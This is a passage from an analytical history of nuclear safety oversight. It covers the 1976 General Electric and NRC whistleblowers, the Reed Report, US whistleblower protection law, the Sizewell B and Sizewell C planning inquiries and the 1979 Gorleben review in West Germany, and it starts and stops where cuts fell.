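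The other three, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, were managers in General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California, and resigned on 2 February. Minor had been responsible for safety and control systems, and Bridenbaugh had led an industry group that reviewed containments. Time's *The San Jose Three* reported that a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had shaken Minor's confidence in some safety systems. The men also objected to reactor sales abroad.

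The three engineers who resigned from General Electric in February 1976 planned to campaign full-time for a California referendum to restrict new reactors. Voters rejected the measure that June. The company said the engineers had never told management of any broad concern. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a group that taught reverence for life, and some scientists suspected that they had timed their resignations for political effect.

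### What the investigations found

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy began hearings on the charges on 18 February. The NRC formed a task group to examine Pollard's points and questioned the other three about theirs. By the end of March, the NRC had told a New York congressman that Pollard's technical points were not new and that its staff were adequately considering the General Electric engineers' concerns. A company manager went further at a meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Working Group No. 4* (1976), saying the critics had not produced "a single new issue".

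The advisory committee was more careful. In *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony*, its chairman, Moeller (1976), told Congress that the issues were "for the most part" familiar, but he listed six that the committee had not considered in that form. The NRC's staff had examined four of these, decided they were not problems and never mentioned them to the committee.

Another of the six was about core spray, which cools the fuel in General Electric's reactors after a pipe breaks by spraying water from rings of nozzles above it. In 1974 a Swedish manufacturer found that steam could narrow the cone of water from its own nozzles. General Electric heard about this in May, tested its nozzles and found that some cones narrowed considerably and others hardly at all. It discussed the results that September with the regulatory staff of the AEC, which was still in charge of licensing, but the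 minutes never reached the advisory committee of outside experts. The company argued that each bundle of fuel got water from many overlapping sprays, so a few narrower cones would make little difference. It may well have been right, but the committee learned of the question from engineers who had resigned, almost a year and a half late.

The New York State Energy Office (1977) independently checked Pollard's charges and agreed with the NRC on all but two points. It found that two steam pipes had only one isolation valve each and did not seem to meet the other requirements. It also criticised the NRC's analysis of tornadoes at Indian Point 2. The NRC had put the chance of the most severe tornado at 2 in 100 million a year, but had not estimated the chance of a weaker one that could still wreck the buildings.

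Pollard had also quoted a staff document saying that members of the advisory committee were "appalled" by the electrical layout of Indian Point 2 in 1970. Moeller could not find the word in the committee's minutes, but he confirmed that its members had been dissatisfied and that the company had then made changes.

Later experience favoured the four engineers on some points and their critics on others:

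| Charge | Answer in 1976–77 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and air rushing into the cooling pools of General Electric's containments could damage them | The company was re-examining the forces but considered the plants safe meanwhile | In the 1980s the NRC made owners of the oldest type strengthen them |
| Steam could disrupt core spray | The NRC's staff saw no significant safety concern | In large tests in the 1980s, water pooled above the fuel, so the spray pattern mattered less |
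| Control rooms and training simulators needed improvement | The NRC's staff had found no problem with the simulators | The NRC demanded improvements to both after the Three Mile Island accident |
| Backup electrical equipment was too close together | The NRC and New York State accepted the layout | A 1980 fire rule made older plants protect one set of shutdown cables from any single fire |
| A broken pipe could make a pump's flywheel burst | The NRC and New York State accepted the design | In the 1980s the NRC let plants disregard such breaks if a pipe would leak noticeably first |

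In the 2011 Fukushima accident, the oldest containments failed to hold in the radioactive material because of a long loss of power and cooling, not the sudden forces in the first row. The accident therefore doesn't prove that the engineers were right about those containments, although people sometimes cite it as proof.

When officials answered that an issue was old, it could still be unfixed. In an April 1976 letter, the advisory committee explained that it called some general safety issues "resolved" in an administrative sense even though their technical evaluation was incomplete. Its example was a reactor that fails to shut down automatically when it should. This happened twice in one week at the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, though operators shut the reactor down by hand.

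### The Reed Report

The three General Electric engineers also told Congress about the Reed Report, an internal study of how to make the company's reactors more reliable. Charles Reed, a senior vice president, had finished it in 1975 with a team of the company's most experienced scientists and engineers. The company had mentioned it in very general terms to two NRC commissioners over lunch at San Francisco airport, but no one at the agency had read it. Four days after the engineers testified, NRC staff went to the company's Washington office to read it. They found many safety issues in it but no new ones.

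The report then came up in the licensing case over Black Fox, a pair of reactors planned for Oklahoma. The intervenors, who had hired the three engineers as consultants, asked the licensing board in May 1978 to admit a contention based on the report. The board called the request inexcusably late, because Hubbard, one of those consultants, had told Congress about the report in 1976 and the intervenors had filed a copy of his testimony that April.

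The intervenors tried again to get the report in October, while cross-examining a company witness about cracks in steel pipes. General Electric (1978) described what followed in its motion to block the resulting subpoena. The company offered to write an account of every safety matter in the report and let the board compare it with the original. The board refused because it wanted the intervenors to have the chance to dispute what the company left out. It ordered the company to show the whole report to the intervenors' lawyers and to Minor, Hubbard and Bridenbaugh, who would understand it better. The company protested that the material was irrelevant and commercially sensitive, but in January 1979 it agreed to provide the report under a protective order.

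Once the NRC had a copy of the report, an Oklahoma foundation requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The commissioners decided in October 1980 to release it, and two of them explained their views in the NRC's *Addendum to October 9, 1980 Decision on Certified Question* (1980). Joseph Hendrie thought the NRC was breaking its word and that companies would stop sharing documents voluntarily. Peter Bradford replied that General Electric had handed over the report under threat of a subpoena, and that the NRC's staff no longer believed publication would seriously harm the company's business. He also pointed out that the public knew about the report only because the engineers had resigned.

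General Electric sued the NRC, and in 1984 an appeals court found that the agency had apparently broken neither the Freedom of Information Act nor its own rules, according to a law reporter's summary (ELR, *General Elec. Co. v. NRC*, 1984). But the company still treated the report as confidential when the NRC (1987) reassessed it. The agency's staff again found no safety issue they did not already know about and no reason to restrict the reactors, though they and the industry were still studying some of the issues 12 years after Reed finished.

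Hendrie had a point that publication can discourage companies from criticising themselves in writing. The protective order at Black Fox reduced that risk, but the board approved it only after the intervenors had learned from insiders what to ask for.

### From employees to paid witnesses

In 1976, Minor, Hubbard and Bridenbaugh founded MHB Technical Associates, a consultancy in San Jose. Its clients included intervenors, state and local governments, and a Swedish government commission, for which it assessed the risk of the Barsebäck nuclear plant. Pollard joined the Union of Concerned Scientists and spent many years criticising the NRC from outside.

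The consultancy gave local governments access to people who knew General Electric's designs and could prepare questions for its experts. But licensing boards did not usually rule the way the consultancy's clients wanted. All three men worked for Suffolk County, which opposed the licence for the Shoreham plant on Long Island. In 1984 Minor and two other witnesses testified that an earthquake could knock out the backup power supply that the plant's owner proposed for low-power tests, according to Suffolk County and State of New York (1984). The board allowed the tests anyway. Over several hundred days of hearings, licensing boards heard more than 200 witnesses on Shoreham and decided most of the disputed issues in the owner's favour, according to a later NRC ruling.

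A board could accept that a former designer was an expert and still prefer the company's specialists, who had often done the relevant calculations themselves. Covering a wide range of subjects could also be a weakness. At Seabrook in New Hampshire, a town and two campaign groups relied on an affidavit from Bridenbaugh, an engineer, to argue that the owners should have to prove they could afford to run the plant and eventually dismantle it. The commissioners refused to reopen the question of whether the owners could afford to run it, but required them to show that money would be available for dismantling if the plant never got beyond low-power tests.

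### Klaus Traube in West Germany

Klaus Traube became a critic after losing his job as a managing director of Interatom, the company building West Germany's fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The domestic intelligence service suspected him of links to terrorists, mainly because he had met Hans-Joachim Klein, who took part in an attack on oil ministers in Vienna in December 1975. Agents broke into Traube's house around New Year 1976 and planted a microphone. They found no evidence against him, but he lost his job after the service passed its suspicions to his employers.

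The magazine *Der Spiegel* revealed the bugging in 1977. The interior minister, Werner Maihofer, at first defended it but later cleared Traube, and Maihofer resigned in 1978, partly because of the affair. By then Traube had turned against nuclear power and become one of its best-informed German opponents. He knew the breeder's technology and costs from having worked on it. He had also experienced the kind of surveillance that the Flowers commission had feared in a plutonium economy.

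Traube had less opportunity than the Americans to use his knowledge in licensing proceedings. German objection hearings do not allow discovery or cross-examination of witnesses under oath, so his influence came mainly through books, public debate and expert advice. Builders finished the Kalkar reactor in 1985, but it never operated.

### Legal protection for nuclear workers

In 1978 Congress added section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act, the law that had created the NRC. The section, now numbered 211, forbids nuclear employers to dismiss or otherwise punish workers for reporting violations or giving evidence in a licensing hearing. A complaint runs as follows:

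1. The worker complains to the Labor Department within 180 days. Until 1992 the limit was 30 days.
2. The department investigates. Under the 1992 rules, the worker has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer can still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.
3. Either side can ask for a full hearing before an administrative law judge.
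4. The loser can ask the department's review board to reconsider, and then go to a federal appeals court.

A worker who wins can get the job back, along with lost pay, damages and legal costs. Since 2005, workers have also been able to take the case to a federal trial court if the department has not reached a final decision within a year. The NRC can fine a plant's owner for retaliation, but it cannot give anyone their job back.

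Vera English, a laboratory technician at a General Electric fuel factory in North Carolina, lost her case because of the short deadline. She had complained about radioactive spills that colleagues had not cleaned up. In May 1984 the company told her that she would lose her job unless she found another post there away from nuclear materials. She was out of work by the end of July and filed a complaint in August. A judge ruled in her favour, but the Secretary of Labor dismissed the case because the 30-day filing period had started in May.

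Courts also disagreed about whether the law protected workers who had complained only to their employer. A quality inspector at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas lost his case in 1984 because he had done only that, and Congress settled the question in the workers' favour in 1992. The section did not mention NRC employees like Pollard until 2005. The law would have done little for the four engineers who resigned in 1976 anyway, since they were not forced out.

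A retaliation complaint to the Labor Department also deals with the worker's treatment rather than the safety problem. In 1983 Rick Parks, an engineer on the clean-up at Three Mile Island, objected that the contractor, Bechtel, was preparing to lift the reactor's 150-ton head with a crane it had not tested properly. The Online Ethics Center's *Rick Parks* describes how the team skipped required procedures and approvals. The Labor Department could decide whether Bechtel had punished Parks for objecting, but only the NRC could stop the lift.

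### How much weight insiders deserve

The General Electric engineers had joined a political campaign before they testified, and clients later paid them to oppose nuclear plants. A board had good reason to consider this, but the applicant's experts also had careers and salaries at stake, and its lawyers could question the critics about their motives in public. Motives matter most when nobody can check what a witness says. Pollard's complaint about the valves hardly depended on his character, because New York's engineers could count the valves in the drawings.

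Insiders' knowledge also goes out of date. The three men had left General Electric about eight years before the Shoreham hearings. Their knowledge had held up fairly well because reactors take so long to build that plants designed in the early 1970s were still waiting for licences, but a former AI company employee's knowledge may be out of date within months. Even with old reactors, a former employee may not know that the company has since repaired a fault or repeated a test.

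Some insiders have a grievance, as Traube did, and may mistake their colleagues' disagreement for a cover-up. Regulators can also be too quick to assume this about an insider. Arnold Gundersen, a manager at a nuclear services firm in Connecticut, lost his job in 1990 after reporting what he considered radiation safety violations, and the firm later sued him. According to his own CV, the NRC's chairman told senators in 1993 that everything Gundersen had said was "absolutely right". Gundersen later worked as an expert witness for opponents of nuclear plants.

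## Testing a safety case before the regulator has finished: Sizewell B

Objectors at the Sizewell B inquiry had to challenge a design that engineers were still changing, which is hard even for well-informed objectors. The state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) wanted to build the power station on the Suffolk coast. It would be Britain's first with a pressurised water reactor, an American type that keeps its cooling water under such high pressure that it doesn't boil.

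The CEGB applied to build Sizewell B in January 1981 (Layfield, 1987, *Sizewell B public inquiry*). The hearing opened two years later in the concert hall at Snape Maltings. Officials expected it to last about six months, but it ended in March 1985. By then Layfield, the inspector, had sat for 340 days, heard 195 witnesses and received over 4,000 letters of objection.

### The order of events

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), the predecessor of today's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), had to license the plant separately. In 1981 the government listed the NII's views among the points relevant to the inquiry, according to Hansard. Ministers had also accepted a parliamentary committee's recommendation that the NII should issue its licence before the inquiry, as Labour's energy spokesman, Stanley Orme, reminded MPs in a debate recorded in Hansard (1987). Objectors would then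 have had a settled design and the regulator's verdict on it. Instead, the minister gave consent before the regulator had finished:

| Date | Safety review | Planning decision |
|---|---|---|
| December 1981 | The CEGB gives the NII a draft safety report | |
| July 1982 | The NII publishes a review with five major concerns | |
| January 1983 | | The inquiry opens |
| March 1985 | | The inquiry closes |
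| January 1987 | The NII expects to finish in two to three months | Layfield's report comes out |
| March 1987 | The NII sees no major obstacle to a licence | The minister gives consent |
| April 1987 | The NII and the CEGB are still finalising the safety report | |
| By December 1987 | The NII has issued the licence | |

Trouble with the design caused much of the delay. In 1981 the National Nuclear Corporation, which was designing the reactor for the CEGB, withdrew its first version, which was too expensive and departed too far from the Missouri plant it was based on. The corporation and the CEGB then prepared a new design much closer to the American one. The NII was also short of staff. There was a reasonable case for starting the inquiry before the NII had finished, since a company may not want to pay for a complete design before it knows whether it can build the plant. But the uncertainty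 put the objectors at a disadvantage.

### What objectors could read

In May 1982 the CEGB published its case in 25 volumes, which weighed more than 100 kilograms and had cost about £5 million to prepare. Ministers had said these papers would include the pre-construction safety report (the safety case for starting to build) (Hansard, 1982). But no final version of the report existed, so objectors had to work from unfinished documents and the NII's criticisms of them.

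Layfield took evidence on the systems that would control the reactor after a fault, but the CEGB did not submit the detailed computer programs to the inquiry, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1987). The main protection system eventually contained about 100,000 lines of code, which specialists were still checking in the early 1990s, long after objectors had lost the chance to ask about it.

*Sizewell B nuclear inquiry*, a 1984 study of the first year of hearings, found that the safety review process limited the examination of many specific design features and encouraged objectors to raise general issues that were largely insoluble. For example, an objector would struggle to prove that a valve is in the wrong place while the designers might still move it, but could argue at length about whether human error can be predicted. Such general arguments can improve a regulator's methods but rarely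 stop an application from being approved.

### Counsel to the inquiry and the assessors

The government's refusal to fund objectors left them with few experts of their own. Layfield partly made up for this by investigating more than British inspectors usually did. He asked for a barrister to assist him, and the Energy Secretary agreed to the appointment of Henry Brooke, according to Hansard (1983). Counsel to an inquiry works for the inspector, not for either side, and can question witnesses on points the parties have neglected.

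Layfield also had four technical assessors, twice as many as Parker had at Windscale. One of them, J. Vennart, director of the Medical Research Council's radiobiology unit, advised on the biological effects of radiation (Hansard, 1982).

*The context and conduct of the Sizewell B inquiry*, another paper from 1984, described the hearing as turning into "something akin to a commission of investigation". In *The Tactics of the Sizewell B Inquiry*, O'Riordan, Kemp and Purdue (1988) also emphasised the investigatory methods, but saw them as an extension of the usual contest between opposing sides. The assessors could tell Layfield when an answer was unconvincing, but they could not complete the CEGB's design or the NII's review.

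### Cottrell and the pressure vessel

One of the longest safety disputes was about the pressure vessel, the steel container that holds the reactor's fuel. It is about four metres across, with walls about 20 centimetres thick, and holds water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. Emergency cooling can cope with a broken pipe, but not reliably with a burst vessel. The CEGB therefore had to show that a burst was so unlikely that the plant did not need to be designed to withstand one.

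Sir Alan Cottrell, a metallurgist and the government's chief scientific adviser, explained his doubts about this to a committee of MPs in January 1974. A crack in steel can grow slowly until it reaches a critical size and then spread almost instantly. If the critical size is greater than the wall's thickness, the crack comes through the wall before it reaches that size, and the leak warns the operators. Cottrell said that in these vessels the critical size was less than the wall's thickness, so one could burst without leaking first. Safety then depended on making the steel to a very high standard and finding any cracks with ultrasound before they grew.

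The Atomic Energy Authority asked the physicist Walter Marshall to lead a study of the problem. His group reported in 1976 and again in 1982 that the vessels could be safe enough under strict conditions, including proof that the ultrasonic inspections worked. Marshall strongly supported the American reactor, and in July 1982 he became chairman of the CEGB. So the main answer to Cottrell came from a group whose leader now ran the applicant, though the group also included scientists from outside the nuclear industry.

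Cottrell was well qualified to judge the answer. He told MPs in 1980 that he was still uneasy, but after Marshall's second report he accepted that a sufficiently robust safety case was possible. According to a University of Cambridge tribute, the report and Cottrell's endorsement strongly influenced the inquiry and the NII's approval.

Cottrell's agreement deprived the objectors of the best-known expert critic of the vessel, but it depended on inspections that nobody could carry out until the vessel existed. A new centre at Risley in Cheshire tested the inspection methods, equipment and staff, and Cottrell chaired its advisory committee from 1983 to 1993. The final report concluded that the inspections could reach the required quality. Many years later, after inspectors found hydrogen flaws in two Belgian vessels, ONR was satisfied that Sizewell B's vessel had none, Nuclear Engineering International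 reported.

Cottrell's doubts therefore led to improvements, but mostly through two decades of work outside the hearing. Layfield could judge whether the conditions were sensible, but he had to trust the CEGB and the NII to meet them.

### What Layfield recommended

Layfield's report of about 3,000 pages recommended consent. He found that the country needed a new power station and that this reactor was likely to be the cheapest option. He also had "good confidence" that it would be safe enough to be tolerable. He called the station a "massive intrusion" into a protected stretch of coast and said that only a proven national interest and the lack of another site could justify it.

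In a passage that an MP read out (Hansard, 1987), Layfield wrote that the examination of safety "was not exhausted", that many matters had received little or no attention, and that the design was too incomplete for a final assessment. He could still recommend consent because he thought highly of the CEGB's and the NII's technical competence. His finding on safety was therefore partly a judgment about whether to trust these institutions, and Wynne had argued the same about the Windscale inquiry.

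Accepting the risks also depended on the economics. In a passage quoted in a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1987), Layfield wrote that the economic benefits to the nation had to outweigh the risks to health and the damage to the area, and he judged that they did. If the benefits turned out to be smaller, the same risks would be harder to justify.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, after the inquiry had finished hearing evidence. Orme wanted the inquiry reopened. The Energy Secretary, Peter Walker, instead took advice from the head of the NII, who told him that the Soviet reactor was a different type and that the accident did not affect Layfield's conclusions. He was right about the design, but the NII was also vouching for its own system of regulation, and objectors had no chance to question its advice.

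Walker let both Houses of Parliament debate the report before he gave consent on 12 March 1987. He refused permission for a second access road, as Layfield had advised, and told MPs that he accepted the substance of the other recommendations (Hansard, 1987). By December the NII had put two of them into the licence conditions, and parish councils near the site had gained the right to nominate members of a local liaison council (Hansard, 1987). The CEGB was also about to publish the safety report that objectors had wanted in 1983, except for commercially sensitive material.

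Layfield had also asked for more consistent safety criteria and public discussion of them, and this request had the most lasting effect. In 1988 the Health and Safety Executive, the NII's parent body, published a paper on how much risk from nuclear power stations people should have to tolerate. It proposed a maximum annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, on top of the duty to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable. British regulators still use this approach.

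### How the economic forecasts fared

Layfield found that the CEGB had significantly overestimated future coal and oil prices, and chose a lower coal price of $86 a tonne for 2000. Fuel prices then fell sharply. By March 1987 Lord Ezra, a former chairman of the National Coal Board, thought $50 more likely. The actual price in north-west Europe in 2000 was about $36.

Orme told MPs that a Cambridge research group, whose earlier work had persuaded Layfield that nuclear power was cheaper, no longer considered that view reliable. The group now thought the uncertainty was very large, though it did not conclude that coal was cheaper. Walker replied in his decision that Sizewell B was still cheapest when he tested the case against considerably lower coal prices. The plant opened in 1995 and cost £2.8 billion, according to IMechE's *When Did Britain Last Build a Nuclear Power Station?*. The estimate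 before construction was £1.55 billion, though inflation explains a good part of the difference.

In *Meeting of closed minds*, the economist John Kay argues that Layfield reached the wrong answer. He accepts that he has the benefit of hindsight but says people could have foreseen each of the changes that undermined the case. By his account, the truth came out about three years after the report, when the government was preparing to sell the electricity industry. Ministers and directors were personally liable for what they told investors, so they withdrew the nuclear stations from the sale.

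Kay blames the inquiry's format, because Layfield's job was to judge the evidence that the parties brought him, and the CEGB's model of the whole electricity system determined what they argued about. Kay compares the barristers' contest to medieval jousting and wants inquiry teams to have the power and resources to investigate for themselves. He also says the national campaign groups had nothing useful to contribute on the business case.

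That is unfair to groups that had asked for money to hire experts and not received it. But other evidence supports his remedy. The Monopolies and Mergers Commission, an official body, investigated the CEGB for about a year and found in 1981 that the CEGB's appraisals of nuclear investments were "seriously defective". Layfield placed too much confidence in the economic case even though he had counsel, assessors and outside consultants.

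### Six months for Sizewell C

The 1990s inquiry into a fifth terminal at Heathrow lasted even longer. The Planning Act 2008 was partly a reaction to such inquiries. Under the Act, ministers set out the need for major projects in national policy statements, and a panel then examines each application within six months. The panel relies mainly on written evidence, asks most of the questions itself, and allows cross-examination only if it thinks this is necessary.

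The examination of Sizewell C, two French-designed reactors next to Sizewell B, shows how much changed:

| | Sizewell B | Sizewell C |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 26 months | Six months in 2021 |
| Questioning | Mostly by the parties and their barristers | Mostly by the panel |
| Hearings | 340 days | About a week of open sessions and 15 hearings on specific issues |
| Need for nuclear power | Open to argument | Largely a matter of existing national policy |
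| Reactor safety | Part of the inquiry | Left to ONR |
| Time from closing to decision | Two years | Nine months |

The new format is much cheaper for an objector, who can make a serious point in writing without paying a barrister to attend for two years. The Sizewell C examiners received 4,204 documents, compared with 1,182 for the Hinkley Point C station in Somerset, according to Walberswick Parish Council's *Planning Inspectorate completes its work on Sizewell C*. Even a short examination could find a serious gap. One of the last hearings dealt with the lack of a source of drinking-quality water for construction or for 60 years of operation. This problem led to the panel's recommendation, which the minister did not follow.

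The local Minsmere Levels Stakeholders Group said in its *Preliminary Meeting Oral Response* that nobody could assess the sea defences because the applicant had presented no design for them in four consultations or in its application.

The order of events has improved since 2007, because British regulators can now assess the safety of a reactor design before a company applies to build it at a particular site. In 2012 they finished assessing the type used at Sizewell C. During that assessment, the public could read much of the safety case online and send comments to the designers, who had to reply. Objectors at Snape had less access to the safety case, but they could question the CEGB's engineers in public.

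### Safety questions in court

Under the 2011 policy statement on nuclear power, examiners were not to duplicate the regulators' work or wait for a licence before deciding. Going ahead before the regulator had finished, which had broken a promise at Sizewell B, was now official policy. ONR licensed Sizewell C in May 2024, almost two years after the planning consent. ONR had explained that construction of the nuclear parts would still need separate permission, which depended on a satisfactory safety case.

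Together Against Sizewell C, the campaign group that challenged the consent, argued that the minister should have assessed the effects of the permanent water supply before approving the station. It also disputed his assumption that the site would be clear of nuclear material by 2140, which matters because the coast is eroding. Holgate rejected the challenge in 2023, holding that the minister could treat the water supply as a separate project, which other authorities would assess later. The Court of Appeal dismissed the group's appeal that December.

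In 2025 the group started another case, about extra flood barriers that the company might need if the sea rose much faster than expected. The company had discussed the barriers with ONR but left them out of its planning application. A safety regulator can sensibly keep such a measure in reserve. But the planning examiners never considered how the barriers would affect the protected marshes around the site, and ONR is not responsible for judging that effect.

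### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Planning and Infrastructure Act, which became law in December 2025, removed the duty on developers of major projects to consult the public before they apply. It also restricts appeals when a High Court judge finds a challenge totally without merit. A new policy statement on nuclear power drops the list of eight approved sites. This gives companies more choice of sites, but may also give objectors more to argue about, because national policy no longer lists the site in advance.

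A government taskforce led by John Fingleton, a former head of the competition regulator, went further in November 2025. It proposed clearer guidance on tolerable risk, the subject Layfield had raised, and a single commission to coordinate nuclear decisions. The head of the Nuclear Industry Association welcomed the report and complained that the existing processes had developed piecemeal, according to The Construction Index's *Nuclear taskforce calls for regulatory reform*. A single decision-maker could catch problems like the flood barriers, which fall between planning and safety. It could also leave objectors with fewer separate decisions to challenge. The minutes in DESNZ's *NGO Forum* (2026) show that the review was on the agenda when energy officials met campaign groups in May 2026.

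Sizewell C's finances have been harder to examine than Sizewell B's were. At Snape the CEGB's figures were often wrong, but its witnesses had to defend them under cross-examination. For Sizewell C, the government has published only a summary of the business case, despite repeated requests for the full version, according to Stop Sizewell C's *Sizewell C the Unanswered Questions* (2026). A report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, has made some of the missing information public.

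## Experts against experts: the Gorleben review and West German objection hearings

The British government refused to pay for objectors' experts at Sizewell B. Nearly four years before that inquiry opened, the government of Lower Saxony, in northern West Germany, had paid 20 critical scientists from several countries to examine plans for a nuclear site at Gorleben. In the spring of 1979, it had them debate the project's defenders for six days. Germans who objected to other nuclear plants had to use the ordinary licensing procedure, which gave them far less help.

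### A site chosen without its neighbours

Gorleben is a village near what was then the East German border. The federal government wanted to put every stage of spent fuel treatment there: storage pools, a reprocessing plant, a factory for plutonium fuel, a plant to turn liquid waste into glass, and a burial site in a salt dome, a mass of rock salt that has pushed up through the layers above it. West Germany tied reactor licences to proof that the waste had somewhere to go. Tiggemann writes in *The Elephant in the Room* that stopping the centre would therefore have meant stopping reactor licences too.

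The state's officials compared 140 salt domes before the premier, Ernst Albrecht, named Gorleben in February 1977. Breloer and Breyer (2013) call this a sound technical selection in their nuclear industry journal article, *Die Entsorgung ist nicht gesichert. Wie es dazu kam*. West German law did not provide for public participation before a site was chosen, and local people learned of the decision afterwards. A 2016 draft from the Bundestag's commission on nuclear waste found that the choice had lacked transparency and accepted criteria. According to BI Lüchow-Dannenberg (2025), the local protest group, a journalist asked Albrecht whether he had picked this thinly populated, conservative district because he expected little protest there. He replied that this could change very quickly.

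The applicant was DWK, a reprocessing company that the electricity industry had set up. Before the formal licensing procedure began, Albrecht promised to find out whether such a centre could be safe in principle.

### How the review worked

The state paid the critics, who worked as the Gorleben International Review, and gave them a secretariat. They divided the work by subject and could ask for information they lacked. A catalogue entry for the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Gorleben international review* lists written questions to the applicant and to the federal government's advisory commissions on reactor safety and radiation protection. The critics delivered their report in March 1979.

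The state had also recruited scientists, known as "counter-critics", to answer the critics. More than 60 scientists from the two sides met in Hanover between 28 March and 3 April for the *Rede – Gegenrede*, roughly "speech and reply". Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist and philosopher, chaired it. Gordon Thompson, who had led the critics' work on hazards, recalled that no lawyers took part and that Albrecht sat through all of it with several of his ministers (Thompson (2003), in *Present Relevance of the Gorleben Hearing*). The scientists questioned one another directly, whereas in an American hearing lawyers would have cross-examined them.

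Thompson was not a neutral judge of the format, which he recommended to the United States, but it did solve two problems that other inquiries had. The critics had the time and money to prepare a full technical case, and the decision-maker heard the argument himself instead of reading an inspector's summary. The main limitation was that the state had chosen both the critics and the question. Albrecht said afterwards that the plutonium economy and foreign policy were not matters for a state government, so the review could not settle much of what had worried objectors at Windscale.

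### The dispute over the stores

The critics' most effective argument concerned the stores, which would hold more than 95 per cent of the site's radioactive material. DWK planned to keep spent fuel tightly packed in pools of water and highly radioactive waste in liquid form. Both need cooling. If cooling fails for long enough, the water boils away and tightly packed fuel can become so hot that its metal cladding burns. Liquid waste can also spread much more easily than solid waste. Jan Beyea, an American physicist, calculated the effects of large hypothetical releases for the review. The critics also considered an attack in wartime, a plausible concern so close to the border.

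The defenders could answer that a reprocessing plant is a chemical factory, with no chain reaction to control. Albrecht accepted this for the plant itself and believed that its operators could control accidents there. He dismissed the "horror scenarios" in which the entire contents of the stores escaped into the air. Yet he agreed that the safety of so much material should not depend on pumps or on people doing their jobs properly.

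The two sides also disagreed about the risk from low doses of radiation, though by less than it seemed. Albrecht told the state parliament, in a statement reprinted in the Deutsches Atomforum's *Rede-Gegenrede* (1979), that about 25 of every 10,000 West Germans died of cancer each year. If all the site's neighbours received 10 millirem a year from the plant, he said, the number would rise to 25.01 by the United Nations committee's method and to 25.06 by the critics' highest estimate. Ten thousand people receiving 10 millirem each receive 100 man-rem in total, so the committee's figure implies 100 deaths per million man-rem and the critics' figure 600. The committee's figure matches the estimate Parker had used at Windscale, but the critics' figure was much closer to the later international estimate of about 500. Albrecht could still reasonably call either increase small.

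The scientists moved closer together on some points. Manfred Popp, an official at the federal research ministry, listed these in a talk that November, printed in Kernforschungszentrum Karlsruhe's *Sammlung der Vorträge anläßlich des 3. Statusberichtes des Projektes Wiederaufarbeitung und Abfallbehandlung* (1980). He said that, in Weizsäcker's view, the debate had largely clarified that spent fuel could be stored for at least 20 years without serious safety problems, that dry storage in transport casks might be better than pools, and that large salt domes were well suited to burial in principle. The scientists still disagreed about the size of the plants, the alternatives to reprocessing, and whether to start building before anyone had properly investigated the salt. Not every geologist accepted the case for salt, either. *Probleme und Risiken bei der geplanten Einlagerung radioaktiver Abfälle*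 (Mauthe, 1979), published in September, covers the problems and risks of using a salt dome in the region in 60 pages.

### What Albrecht decided

Albrecht announced his conclusions on 16 May 1979. On safety he gave a conditional yes:

| Subject | Albrecht's finding | His condition |
|---|---|---|
| Routine discharges | They could stay well below the legal limits of 30 millirem a year each for air and water | A limit of 10 millirem |
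| Store for incoming fuel | DWK's design was unacceptable | Cooling that needed neither machinery nor reliable staff |
| Highly radioactive liquid waste | It could spread too easily | No storage in liquid form in normal operation |
| War | Nobody could rule out an attack | A plan for moving dispersible material underground |
| Theft of plutonium by employees | Complete protection was impossible | The federal government had to decide whether to accept the risk |
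| Burial in salt | The risk to later generations was small in a suitable dome | Drilling and underground exploration |

Albrecht said that with these changes the centre would be no more dangerous than other industries people had got used to. He then advised the federal government not to go ahead with reprocessing. Breloer and Breyer summarise him as saying that the centre was not politically achievable, but he was less definite in parliament, where he said that the political conditions for the plant did not exist "for the time being, at least".

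He had two reasons. Reprocessing would be worthwhile only with fast breeder reactors, and the country would not decide on those for years. He also thought it wrong to build the plant before large parts of the population were convinced that it was necessary and safe, although the law would have allowed it. He gave particular weight to the people who lived nearby. But he had little sympathy for the protests themselves, which he put down to a fear of death and a wish to remove every risk from life.

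### Review, protest or Three Mile Island

The hearing opened on the day of the Three Mile Island accident, and Tiggemann writes that the news hit it "like a bombshell". Farmers from around Gorleben were driving their tractors to Hanover, where about 100,000 people joined them for a demonstration on 31 March. All three events happened in one week, so nobody can measure exactly what each contributed. Albrecht's statement helps somewhat, because in it he treated the design separately from the decision not to build.

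The review most clearly influenced the design. Albrecht's conditions for the stores addressed the hazards the critics had emphasised, and Thompson was right that the state refused the centre as DWK had proposed it. The federal government had already found the plan basically acceptable in 1977, on the advice of its own reactor safety commission. West Germany later stored its spent fuel dry, in thick-walled casks, including in a building at Gorleben. The critics can claim to have strengthened the case for these casks, which were already under development.

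The decision to drop the reprocessing plant owed more to protest. On the technical evidence alone, Albrecht could have told DWK to redesign the stores and apply again. He attributed his refusal to public opinion and to divisions within the Social Democrats and Free Democrats, his opponents, who governed in Bonn. Breloer and Breyer, who supported the centre, regard this as political calculation by a premier who wanted the plant built in another state. They are probably right about his motives, but they go too far in saying that the hearing favoured the centre, because they leave out the changes he demanded.

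The Three Mile Island accident damaged trust in the experts, though it showed little about reprocessing because it happened in a power reactor. Experts in Hanover were assuring their audience that engineers could control accidents while engineers in Pennsylvania were struggling to do so. Public fear had been growing for several years, and the farmers had already set off when the accident happened, so it probably made an existing problem much worse for Albrecht.

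The debate also made it easier for Albrecht to reject the centre. Public protest gave him a reason to do so, but without the finding that spent fuel could be stored safely for several decades, rejection would have put every reactor licence in the country in doubt and threatened to close down the nuclear industry. He described this finding as something new that had come out of the symposium.

The federal government defended its plan the same day. In September it agreed with the states to keep working towards a reprocessing plant but also to study direct burial of spent fuel. Exploration of the Gorleben salt dome went on until 2012, apart from a ten-year break that began in 2000. A 2013 law ended the exploration and started a new search for a burial site. The agency in charge of that search ruled out the dome on geological grounds in 2020.

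### The ordinary procedure

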